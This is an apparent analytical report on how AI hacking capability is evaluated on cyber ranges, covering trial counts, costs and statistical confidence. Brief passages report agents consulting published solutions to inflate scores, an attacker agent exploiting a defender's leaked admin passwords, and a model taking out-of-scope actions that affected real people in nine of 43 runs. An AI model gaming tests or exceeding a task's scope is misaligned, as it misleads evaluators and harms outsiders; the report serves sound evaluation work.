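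The Last Ones has four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The hosts are probably virtual machines, given the setup Ghanem described. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on industrial equipment, while the attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps.

In May 2026, AISI reported ten attempts on each range with a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, and ten on The Last Ones with GPT-5.5. Ten was not universal, though. A chart that AISI published in April, which plots progress on The Last Ones against tokens used, combines several sample sizes:

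- Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.
- Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that.
- GPT-5.3-Codex had ten runs up to 10 million tokens and five beyond that.
- Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o had ten runs up to 10 million tokens and none beyond that.

For Opus 4.5, the average at 100 million tokens uses a third as many runs as the average at 10 million. The average could also jump at 10 million tokens simply because ten runs drop out. AISI marks that point with a dashed line.

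In May, AISI had only two ranges, so it left them out of its estimate of the length of tasks that models can complete. It later tested seven models on an existing range and a new one in 122 runs, or about nine per model on each range.

AISI runs many more trials on its narrow tasks, which are mostly self-contained hacking problems. In its comparison of open and closed models, each model made five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. That is 350 attempts per model, compared with ten on The Last Ones.

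### Eight company networks in containers

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight networks that imitate companies' internal systems. Each network has between 15 and 23 hosts, for a total of 156. Every host is a Docker container, and the experiments ran on one server with 64 processor threads and 247 GiB of memory.

The agent starts with the address of an entry point and tries to take over as many hosts as it can. It proves each success by writing a marker file to the host. Some hosts restart during the trial, so the agent has to keep a way back in. Others run software that removes suspicious files.

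Each system attempted each network only three times under each of three conditions: without hints, with a map of the network, and with the map and details of the network's weaknesses. That makes 432 trials, or 72 per system.

A trial ended after 500 rounds or two hours, so 432 trials could take at most 864 range-hours. The average times that Liu and colleagues report for each system imply a total of about 655 range-hours, or 91 minutes per trial. The trials without hints took about 225 of those hours.

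Running the eight networks one at a time would have taken 27 days, and running them all at once would have taken less than four. All eight would probably fit on the server, since 156 containers at 1 GB each need 156 GB. If the hosts were virtual machines with 6 GB each, the server would hold one network or perhaps two at a time, and the same trials would take two to four weeks.

The main sacrifice is Windows. Liu and colleagues list attacks on Windows domains among the things they did not test.

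### Virtual machine networks with few sessions

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used heavier networks and ran fewer trials. Their eight MHBench networks have 2 to 30 hosts and run on OpenStack, with a limit of 60 minutes per session. They tried two attacking models on all eight networks, then tested two defending models on two of them in 16 arrangements. Each result appears to come from one session, which would make 32 sessions and at most 32 range-hours.

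Their two commercial networks were closer to a real organisation's. One imitates a technology company with about 20 hosts in seven segments, including a Windows domain and a set of monitoring tools. The other imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 hosts, and each organisation has its own Active Directory forest. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list ten sessions on these networks, lasting from about 4 to 22 hours and totalling about 86 hours:

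- The company network had two sessions without a defender and one with each of the two defending models.
- The two-organisation network had four sessions without a defender and one with each defending model.

Even the repeated sessions were not exact repeats of one trial. The researchers also used the undefended sessions to choose between a single agent and teams of agents. They describe the 48 hours on the two-organisation network as cumulative and list regained access as the outcome of one session, so the agent may have built on its work from earlier sessions.

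Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' most striking result is that a defending agent kept the attacker out of every host on the two-organisation network. This result comes from one session with each defending model. They caution that defences vary between runs and that single runs are not enough to assess them.

### Container benchmarks with hundreds of runs

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents both build and attack the networks. The agents first attacked each of 257 packaged vulnerable applications separately and recorded what access it gave. They then linked compatible applications into three-stage attacks, placed them in company-style networks, and attacked each network end to end to check that the route worked.

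Of 1,840 candidate networks, 1,148 passed. Starting a candidate and completing the first check took 16.2 minutes on average, or about 500 range-hours for all 1,840. The check favours attacks that DeepSeek V4-Pro could complete with the exploits already available, so the collection may leave out some harder routes that a stronger model could find.

The 1,148 networks contain 287 different attacks, each placed in four networks with different background hosts. Jiang and colleagues gave each model one run per condition, with a limit of one hour. They recorded 5,541 attacks, including those that checked the networks. Between 24.5 and 47 per cent of the runs that broke into the first host failed to complete the attack, depending on the model and conditions.

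Smaller tasks make hundreds of runs possible on a single desktop computer. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) reports 600 runs with three models on one Apple computer with 64 GB of memory. Each run used one container for the agent and one for the target, and took about two and a half minutes on average. With two running at a time, the 600 runs took 12.7 hours, or about 25 range-hours in total, and cost $40.88 in model fees.

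*ReproBench* (2026) gave each model three attempts at reproducing 30 known vulnerabilities, for 450 runs in total on one machine with 128 GB of memory. Each run had its own container, which the researchers discarded afterwards. These tasks are useful for measuring a specific skill, but none requires the agent to navigate a network.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses containers for larger scenarios, with simulated employees and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Irregular does not publish how many hosts these networks have or how many times it runs them. Its results for shorter tasks are also hard to compare with other evaluators' without knowing how many attempts the model had. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, which is more likely with more attempts at each challenge.

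### Hosts that make a network larger but not longer

The number of hosts in a network can be a poor guide to the length of an attack. In Liu and colleagues' eight networks, only 43 of the 156 hosts are on the intended attack route, three to six per network. The other 113, about 14 per network, are decoys or supporting services.

Enlarging a network with decoys takes less work than adding vulnerable hosts. A decoy only needs a believable service, while a designer has to give a vulnerable host a weakness that works, connect it to the next stage and test the whole route. Running decoys in containers also saves memory. At 0.5 GB each, 14 decoys in containers need 7 GB, while 14 decoys in virtual machines with 6 GB each need 84 GB, the same as 14 targets.

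Decoy hosts make the test more realistic, because most hosts in a real network are of no immediate use to an attacker. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness and often failed to work out which hosts mattered. A decoy can therefore add many tokens to a trial even though it uses almost no memory.

Evaluators can also enlarge a network easily by copying a vulnerable host. MHBench's largest network has ten web servers, ten employee computers and ten databases. The web servers share one vulnerability, and the employee computers accept the same default password, so a few discoveries decide most of the score. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 20 of the 30 flags by taking over the web servers and employee computers. It missed all ten databases because it never found the one connection that led to them.

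Jiang and colleagues' collection makes better use of extra hosts. Its four versions of each attack keep the attack the same but change the surroundings, so an evaluator can estimate how much a larger network slows an agent down. An evaluator cannot estimate this by comparing The Last Ones with a 30-host MHBench network, because the attacks differ too.

### The designs compared

The table leaves out Cooling Tower and the smallest container tasks. It includes *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), in which agents try to break encryption methods, as an example of a container benchmark with unusually heavy tasks.

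| Design | Hosts per network | Built from | Runs per model on each network or task | Limit per run | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, The Last Ones | about 20 | Probably virtual machines | 10; only 5 at large budgets for some models | 100 million tokens | none reported |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, MHBench | 2–30 | Virtual machines | apparently 1 | 60 minutes | none reported |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, commercial networks | about 15 and 20 | Virtual machines | 2–4 without a defender, 1 with each defender | none | 1 affected by crashes |
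| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Dante | 15 | Rented practice lab | 10 with Opus 4.5 and a single agent | about 8 hours | 8 of 10 |
| Liu and colleagues | 15–23 | Containers | 3 at each hint level | 500 rounds or 2 hours | 12 refusals |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 targets plus background hosts | Containers | 1 | 1 hour | repeated, not counted |
| *CryptanalysisBench* | 1 | Containers | 2 | 2 hours, then 2 for the final attack | none reported |

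The Last Ones has more runs per model than any container design in the table. The container projects get their large totals by adding tasks, hint levels and models.

### How evaluators lose runs

The worst losses were in Dante, the rented lab, where connection and software faults spoiled eight of Opus 4.5's ten runs. The valid share of runs, v in the cost identity, was therefore 0.2. If the spoiled runs had cost as much as complete ones, each valid trial would have cost five times as much as a single run.

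The lab's owner does not let customers inspect the hosts, collect their logs or install software on them. It has also withdrawn an earlier attack-and-defence service, so nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give these problems as reasons for moving to networks they could control.

Longer runs are more likely to hit such faults. If a connection has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any hour, it will fail in 1 per cent of one-hour sessions but about 14 per cent of 15.4-hour sessions. An evaluator can reduce the damage by letting the agent reconnect and continue, if the network and the agent's notes are intact.

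Some faults spoil part of a result without ending the run. In the first session on the company network, Windows workstations crashed and prevented the agent from taking over every host. It gained full control of 6 of 13 hosts, compared with 11 in the second session. With only two sessions, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the crashes.

Agents can also invalidate a run themselves. On Dante, a team of agents captured 19 flags, but the researchers found that the team had looked up published solutions. The researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. In another experiment, the attacking agent found the defender's instructions on a machine they shared and used the administrator passwords in them. The researchers then gave the two agents separate machines, which made the trials more trustworthy but added a host to every copy of the network.

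Refusals are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues excluded from their success rates 12 trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. That makes sense for estimating what the model could do without its safeguards, but a refusal is a valid failure when estimating what an ordinary customer could do with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI retried until it complied.

These choices make published trial counts less comparable than they look. Jiang and colleagues repeat runs that fail for infrastructure reasons and count only the usable ones, so their totals don't show how many attempts were needed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report the best of ten runs for Dante, although only two ran properly.

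### How much of this is due to infrastructure?

Few evaluators explain how they chose their number of trials, but some papers describe practical obstacles to testing. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI hacking tests, says that networks with many hosts are relatively expensive to build and maintain. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) criticise other benchmarks for complex setup and for running tasks one after another. Their own Docker-based framework runs several tasks at once to save time.

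*CryptanalysisBench* ran as many tasks at once as its local hardware and the capacity of the model service allowed. Each container had 8 processor cores and 20 GB of memory, more than three times the 6 GB assumed here for a Windows virtual machine, so containers save memory only when the work inside them is light.

For the other designs, the evidence on what limited the number of runs is indirect, and much of it suggests that the network was not the cause. AISI used the same network for runs of 10 million and 100 million tokens, so neither the cost of building it nor its startup time can explain why the sample fell from 15 runs to five. The longer runs had higher token costs and occupied the network for longer.

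The difference in the number of trials between AISI's two kinds of test also closely matches the difference in their token limits. There are 35 times as many attempts at narrow tasks as runs on The Last Ones, but each run can use 40 times as many tokens. Ten runs can therefore use up to 1 billion tokens, and the 350 attempts at narrow tasks, limited to 2.5 million tokens each, can use up to 875 million. AISI does not say that it chose the number of trials to make these totals similar, and many attempts end well below the limit.

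AISI does not always use the low cost of containers to run more repeats. Its April results show an average of ten runs on its easier hacking tasks for models up to Claude Opus 4, but only five from GPT-5 onwards. These tasks need little hardware, so a shortage of servers probably does not explain the reduction.

Liu and colleagues could probably have afforded more server time. A server like theirs costs about $3.10 an hour at Google Cloud's rates, so running all 432 trials, eight networks at a time, would cost about $255. Renting a separate Linux virtual machine for every host would raise that to about $1,240. Opus 4.7's trials alone used about 2.4 billion tokens, if the paper's cost figures are in millions of tokens, as seems likely. At the price AISI paid for Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost about $2,000.

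Running ten attempts instead of three would have taken the server about 11 days rather than less than four, but it would have raised token use across all six systems from about 11 billion to 37 billion. *ReproBench* also used three attempts per task, so the choice of three may partly follow convention.

Machine prices explain even less about MHBench. Thirty small Linux virtual machines cost about $2.90 an hour, so ten one-hour sessions on the largest network would cost about $29. Setup and staff time are more plausible obstacles. In long sessions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent sometimes stopped until an operator told it to continue, which is inconvenient in a 22-hour session on any network.

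Small networks do not guarantee many trials either. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested agents on well-known single-machine targets, which are far too small for host density to matter, and ran one to five trials per condition. The paper lists the small samples as a weakness.

Infrastructure probably has a larger effect on how many different networks evaluators test and what they contain. Jiang and colleagues could generate hundreds of networks because other people had already packaged the vulnerable applications, and a program could start and check each combination in about 15 minutes. Evaluators cannot assemble a Windows domain from those packages, so someone has to build it, install the machines, design a route through them and repair whatever breaks after a restore. This helps explain why AISI had two ranges in May 2026, while Jiang and colleagues had 1,148 by August.

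## What can ten or twelve trials show?

Ten trials can show that a model is able to take over a network, but they leave its success rate very uncertain. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may have a long-run success rate as low as 7 per cent or as high as 65 per cent. A model that succeeds in all of twelve attempts may still fail a quarter of the time in the long run.

### Which success rates fit a result

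The simplest way to analyse trials is to treat each one as a success or a failure and assume that the model has a fixed but unknown chance of success. The number of successes then varies by luck. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent gets exactly three successes in ten trials 27 per cent of the time. It gets at most one about 15 per cent of the time, and five or more about as often.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes true rates that would make the observed result very unlikely. If a model succeeds in three of ten trials, the lower limit is 6.7 per cent, the true rate at which it would get three or more successes only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is 65 per cent, the rate at which it would get three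 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time.

The same method gives these intervals for AISI's results:

| Model and network | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
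| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Running ten times as many trials makes the interval only about a third as wide. Thirty successes in 100 trials, for example, give an interval of 21 to 40 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. If six copies of a network share an overloaded server, one fault can ruin all six trials, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

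### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars use a shortcut based on the normal distribution, the bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language model tests. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of trials, then:

**95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

The shortcut works because the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve. Miller had large question sets in mind, and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions. With ten trials, the average can only be 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on, which fits a smooth curve poorly.

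For three successes in ten, the shortcut gives 2 to 58 per cent, which is too low at both ends but not absurd. For one success in ten, it gives −9 to 29 per cent, which includes impossible negative rates. For twelve successes in twelve, p × (1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width and the model appears certain to succeed. The standard error built into Inspect, AISI's testing framework, is based on the same theory and is also zero in that case.

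The shortcut is especially misleading for weak models. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent fails all ten trials 35 per cent of the time, and the shortcut then gives an interval from zero to zero. For such a model, the nominal 95 per cent interval therefore contains the true rate only about 65 per cent of the time.

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the shortcut on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly. It cannot estimate uncertainty when all twelve trials succeed, because every resample also contains twelve successes.

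Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a corrected form of the shortcut, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about how likely each success rate is and updates it with the results. For three successes in ten, the Wilson interval is 11 to 60 per cent, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely is 11 to 61 per cent. Both are a little narrower than the exact interval but still span about 50 percentage points.

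### Telling two models apart

AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had each solved it three times. Luck could easily explain the difference between three successes and six.

If one model succeeds in three of ten runs and another in six, Fisher's exact test can show how easily chance could produce that difference. If the two models were equally good, so that the nine successes could have fallen on any of the 20 runs, a split at least this uneven would happen 37 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want this figure, called the p-value, to be below 5 per cent before they call a difference statistically significant. Against a model with three successes in ten, a second model would need nine, because eight would give a p-value of 7 per cent.

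AISI also had results from Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had not completed it, and the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, pooling the two ranges gives 3 successes in 20 for the earlier checkpoint and 9 in 20 for the newer one, with a p-value of about 8 per cent. The newer checkpoint probably was better, but these counts are not strong evidence of it.

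Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that exists. If one model's true success rate is 30 per cent and another's is 60 per cent, Fisher's test has a power of only about 12 per cent with ten runs of each. The evaluator would find no significant difference about seven times in eight, even though one model succeeds twice as often as the other.

Evaluators commonly aim for 80 per cent power. For two models on one network, with true rates p₁ and p₂, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to:

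**trials per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 7.85 comes from the choice of 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. For 30 and 60 per cent, the formula gives 40 trials per model. A common textbook version, which averages the two rates in part of the calculation, gives 42. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 49. The textbook version gives these numbers for other differences, with each trial lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy:

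| True success rates | Trials per model | Range-hours per model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 80% | 15 | 231 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 647 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | 1,432 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | 5,482 |

A large difference between two models shows up in very few trials. If one model succeeds in all four of its runs and another fails all four, the p-value is 3 per cent. Luck could hardly explain the opposite results that AISI got from GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, even if Sol had only four runs. Ten or twelve trials can therefore detect a sudden jump in ability, but they are a poor way to measure steady progress from one model to the next.

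### What 42 trials would take

Running 42 trials of 15.4 hours each takes 647 hours, or 27 days, on one copy of the network. The 15-machine Windows network priced earlier would cost about $1,900 for that time, and tokens would cost about $7,100 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate. Comparing two models doubles the time and both costs unless the evaluator has already tested one of them.

In a four-day window, each copy can finish six trials, so the evaluator needs seven copies. A server with 768 GB of memory has room for exactly seven. With half-hour resets, the schedule leaves only about an hour to spare, so the evaluator would want a second server.

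The total depends heavily on the model. If every run matched GPT-6.2 Astra's record of 5 hours 18 minutes, 42 runs would take 223 range-hours. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, they would take 1,789 range-hours and need 21 copies of the range to finish in four days. A model with a 30 per cent success rate would also need more than 647 range-hours, because most of its runs would continue to the token limit. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace, a failed run with a limit of 100 million tokens would last 21 hours. The total would then be about 810 range-hours.

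Such samples are much easier to collect on container networks where attacks are shorter. GPT-5.5 spent an average of 85 minutes on each of the eight networks that Liu and colleagues built, so 42 trials would take about 60 range-hours.

### One success, or none

One genuine success shows that a model can take over a particular network under the test conditions, even if every other trial fails. The evaluator only has to check the log for signs that the agent found a published solution or benefited from a fault in the test. One success in ten trials is consistent with a success rate anywhere between 0.3 and 45 per cent, but the rate doesn't matter if the evaluator is asking only whether the attack is possible.

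Showing that a model is reliable takes many more trials. A model needs 36 successes in a row to bring the lower limit of the exact interval to at least 90 per cent, 72 for 95 per cent and 368 for 99 per cent. If it fails once, reaching 90 per cent takes 54 trials instead of 36. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes show that it usually solves Zero Energy, but twelve more successes would raise the lower limit to only 86 per cent.

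A run of failures is only weak evidence that a model cannot succeed. Irregular illustrated cost per success with a cryptography task that had a success rate of 1.7 per cent. A model with that rate would fail all of its first ten attempts 84 per cent of the time, yet a success cost only $224 on average. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate to 1 per cent takes 368 trials without a success. At 21 hours each, those trials would occupy one copy of a network for 322 days. Few evaluators will ever run that many on a large network, so they cannot use failures alone to rule out rare successes.

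A trial can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. When the first Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI noted that it had become stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. It never properly reached the industrial equipment, so the result was poor evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. A low token limit can also cause such failures, since AISI found that models solved some tasks only late in very long runs.

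### Counting the best of several attempts

Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts at one network are independent and each has a success rate of p, then:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model with a 30 per cent success rate has a pass@3 of 66 per cent and a pass@10 of 97 per cent. An evaluator with ten runs can estimate pass@3 by calculating the share of all possible groups of three runs that contain at least one success. If three of the ten runs succeeded, 85 of the 120 groups contain a success, which gives an estimate of 71 per cent. This estimate is still subject to the uncertainty of the ten runs. Success rates of 7 and 65 per cent correspond to a pass@3 of 19 and 96 per cent respectively.

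Like cost per success, pass@k suits attackers who can retry without being noticed. For other attackers, the single-attempt rate, pass@1, is the better guide.

Papers use the term "pass@3" in different ways. Liu and colleagues report a "Pass@3 (Avg.)", the average success rate over three attempts, and a "Pass@3 (Max)", which counts a target as solved if any of the three succeeded. Only the second is pass@3 in the usual sense. On the eight company networks, GPT-5.5 without hints scored 31.7 per cent on the first measure and 43.9 per cent on the second.

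The formula predicts 68 per cent from an average of 31.7 per cent. It fails here because the average combines easy and hard targets. GPT-5.5 took over some hosts in nearly every run and others in none, and extra attempts add little in either case. An evaluator should calculate pass@k for each target separately and then average the results.

### Credit for part of an attack

Recording only success or failure discards most of what happens in a long trial. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which let AISI give partial credit. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. No model before Mythos Preview had finished the attack, so partial scores were the only way to rank the earlier models.

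Mythos Preview's average lead of six steps over Opus 4.6 came mostly from three of its ten runs. Those three runs got past the point where it usually stopped and completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average.

Counting the steps completed in ten 32-step runs gives fewer than 320 independent observations, because the steps in a run succeed and fail together. An agent that fails to steal one password, for example, may lose every step that depends on it. Three of Mythos Preview's runs scored 32 and the other seven averaged 18, so the standard deviation of its scores, a measure of their spread, must have been at least 7 steps. If Opus 4.6's scores varied as much, the six-step gap between the models has a margin of error of about 6.5 steps either way. The gap is therefore not conclusive, but it is better evidence of a difference than three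 successes against none, which gives a p-value of 21 per cent.

An average step count gives every step equal weight. Reading a shared folder may take a minute and stealing a domain administrator's credentials may take hours, yet each adds one to the score. A model that completes 30 of 32 steps may be nearly finished or may be stuck at a step it can never complete. Evaluators can partly address this by reporting which milestones each run reached, as AISI does on its progress chart.

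Counting steps also requires a planned route. Zero Energy has none, so AISI had no equivalent list of steps for it. Liu and colleagues instead count the hosts an agent has taken over, which works for any route, but they warn that their automatic checks may miss partial progress and unexpected attacks.

Time and cost can still distinguish models whose success rates have reached the maximum. Success counts cannot rank the two Astra models on Zero Energy, but their median times differ clearly, at 15.4 and 42.6 hours.

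### Variation between runs and between networks

Liu and colleagues' tests show how much an agent's results can vary between runs under the same conditions. In one part of the benchmark, agents looked for 110 known vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, with three runs per application. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the vulnerabilities across the three runs. It found 14 of those in only one run, and the reported averages imply that it found five in all three.

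The same thing happened on the company networks. In one attempt at a host running ActiveMQ, a message-passing service, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made exploit from a standard toolkit and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the host.

Three runs are too few to rank models with similar abilities. Kimi-2.6 gained control of 12.2 per cent of the targets in the run reported as its single attempt but averaged 5.7 per cent over three runs, so the other two averaged about 2.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 ranked first of the six systems in both the single-attempt figures and the three-run averages, but the order below it changed. GLM-5.1 fell from third in the single-attempt figures to fifth in the averages, while Claude Opus 4.7 rose from a tie for fourth to second.

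Liu and colleagues draw this variation as a band from the worst run to the best, which readers could mistake for a confidence interval. The band has only a 75 per cent chance of containing the model's true median score with three runs, and over 99 per cent with ten, but it also tends to widen as runs are added. Some bands on AISI's chart for The Last Ones come from five runs and others from ten, so a wider band does not necessarily mean a less consistent model.

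More runs on one network reduce this kind of uncertainty, but they don't show how much results vary between networks. The best agents took over nearly everything on some of Liu and colleagues' eight networks but got no further than the entry point on others. An evaluator who had built only one of the eight could have concluded that the agents were excellent or useless, and running a hundred trials on it would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

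Miller's analysis of test questions separates the two kinds of variation, and it applies equally well to networks. If an evaluator runs K trials on each of n networks, then:

**standard error = √[(V + W ÷ K) ÷ n]**

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the average over all networks of that kind. V is the variance of the true success rate from one network to another, and W is the average variance between runs on the same network. Increasing the number of runs per network, K, reduces only the error due to W, while increasing the number of networks, n, also reduces the error due to V.

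In one of Miller's examples, true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, which makes V equal to 1/12 and W to 1/6. Several possible designs then compare as follows:

| Networks | Trials on each | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 29 points |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 22 points |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 13 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |
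| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points |

Ninety extra trials on a single network reduce the error by only three points. Liu and colleagues' design of eight networks with three trials each has a much lower error with a quarter as many trials. Real networks may vary less than those in this example, which would make the advantage smaller.

The formula assumes that the networks are a random sample of the ones the evaluator cares about, but no test collection is. Designers often reuse software, layouts and ideas, so ten networks from one team may behave more like three or four independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) raises the same issue in planning the precision of model tests. The test networks can also all differ from real ones in the same direction, and adding more trials or similar networks won't reveal this error.

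Counting hosts as separate trials makes the error bars much too small, because hosts on one network share passwords, routes and faults. Miller found a comparable effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage made the standard error three times as large. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped data is unreliable when there are few groups, and they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates variation both within and between groups.

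When AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, it accounted for variation between tasks as well as between runs by resampling both. But only six of the narrow tasks behind that estimate were hard enough to take an expert eight hours or more.

Testing two models on the same networks makes comparisons more precise, because a network that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between their scores. This pairing halves the variance of the difference, by Miller's formula, if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. It needs no extra trials, but the evaluator has to keep the networks unchanged until the next model is tested.

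## How often can the same network be rerun on new models?

An evaluator with one copy of a Windows range can run ten long trials on each of three models in under three weeks. A server full of containers can finish a larger set of trials in a day. Monthly reruns are therefore practical with either technology, but keeping the network the same from month to month is difficult, and a new model may solve it before the evaluator has made much use of it.

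### Why one result per model is not enough

AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully between versions of one model, even without a new release. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones six times in ten, while the checkpoint AISI tested in April 2026 solved it three times in ten. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

The rise on The Last Ones may be due to chance. AISI's post also doesn't mention rerunning the earlier checkpoint alongside the newer one, which would have ruled out changes in the test as a cause. But the April result for Cooling Tower was out of date by May, and anyone still relying on it would have believed that no model could complete the range.

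Published counts can also change. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but AISI's May post gives three of ten and doesn't explain the difference. A result is much easier to interpret if the evaluator also publishes the checkpoint, date and test version.

AISI keeps the software around the model and the token budget fixed on its narrow tasks so that it can compare results over time, although it accepts that this understates what newer models can do. Without the token cap, newer models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate how long a task they can handle. Comparing Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o with newer models at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would require new runs of the two older models, because their earlier runs stopped at 10 million.

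Evaluators sometimes have to change test conditions for safety. In summer 2026, AISI's hacking tests normally gave the agent internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that this is no longer standard. In nine of 43 runs on a capture-the-flag task, Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. An agent without internet access cannot download a tool or look up an error message, so it may score lower than Mythos 5 even if the model is just as capable.

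### What a monthly schedule costs

The range time for one round of tests is:

**range-hours = M × R × n × h**

M is the number of models, R the number of networks, n the number of trials of each model on each network, and h the hours per trial. Suppose an evaluator tests three models a month, two new and one older for comparison. The container suite resembles Liu and colleagues' eight company networks, with trials of about an hour and a half. The virtual machine range is the 15-machine Windows network priced earlier, and its trials have GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and token cost on Zero Energy.

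| | Container suite | Virtual machine range |
|---|---|---|
| Models (M) | 3 | 3 |
| Networks (R) | 8 | 1 |
| Trials on each network (n) | 5 | 10 |
| Hours per trial (h) | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Trials a month | 120 | 30 |
| Range-hours a month | 180 | 462 |
| Machines and licences a month | $70 | $1,360 |
| Tokens a month | $3,360 | $5,040 |
| Total a year | $41,000 | $77,000 |

The container figures assume that one server runs all eight networks at once for $3.10 an hour and that each trial uses $28 of tokens. The token estimate is roughly what each of Liu and colleagues' trials with Claude Opus 4.7 would have cost at the price AISI paid for Opus 4.6. The server finishes the month's trials in 22.5 hours. One copy of the Windows range needs 19 days, which leaves time for resets and repairs. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, the same 30 trials would take 53 days, so the evaluator would need a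 second copy to stay on schedule.

Staff time could cost as much as the container suite's tokens. If checking the log of each container trial takes half an hour, 120 trials a month require 60 hours of checking. Thirty long intrusions require the same total if each log takes two hours to check.

Costs rise sharply when the evaluator changes the agent software and wants to keep earlier models in the comparison. Rerunning six old models ten times each on the Windows range would add 60 trials, costing about $12,800 and taking 38 days on one copy of the range. It is cheaper to rerun one or two reference models with both the old and the new software, but ten runs of each are enough to detect only a large shift.

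### How a virtual machine network ages

Software licences are the most predictable problem. The free evaluation editions of Windows expire within months, and trials of security products can be much shorter. In *Improving Your Simple Windows Domain for Offensive Testing*, Palk (2026) added one such product, Elastic Defend, to a small practice network. The free version detects and blocks malware, and a 30-day trial adds features such as memory analysis and detection of malicious behaviour. Users can ask for another 30 days, but Palk did not know how often the company would agree.

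If the network's security software runs on a trial licence, the licence could expire between monthly rounds. The machines would still start and the intended attack would still work, but the network would have fewer defences. A new model might then score higher than an old one only because the security software no longer detected its methods.

Installing software updates may close the route the attack depends on or alter how a service responds. If evaluators skip the updates, the test gets easier over time, because researchers publish details of flaws that were unknown when the evaluators froze the network. GPT-6.2 Astra had to do original research to break into Zero Energy in November 2026, but a model tested on the same software a year later may recognise an old version of Windows and use a published exploit.

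Rebuilding the network from scripts can also change it. The scripts usually start from a base image, a ready-made installation of Windows or Linux that its publisher replaces from time to time. If the scripts download the current image, a network rebuilt in March may lack a vulnerability it had the previous September.

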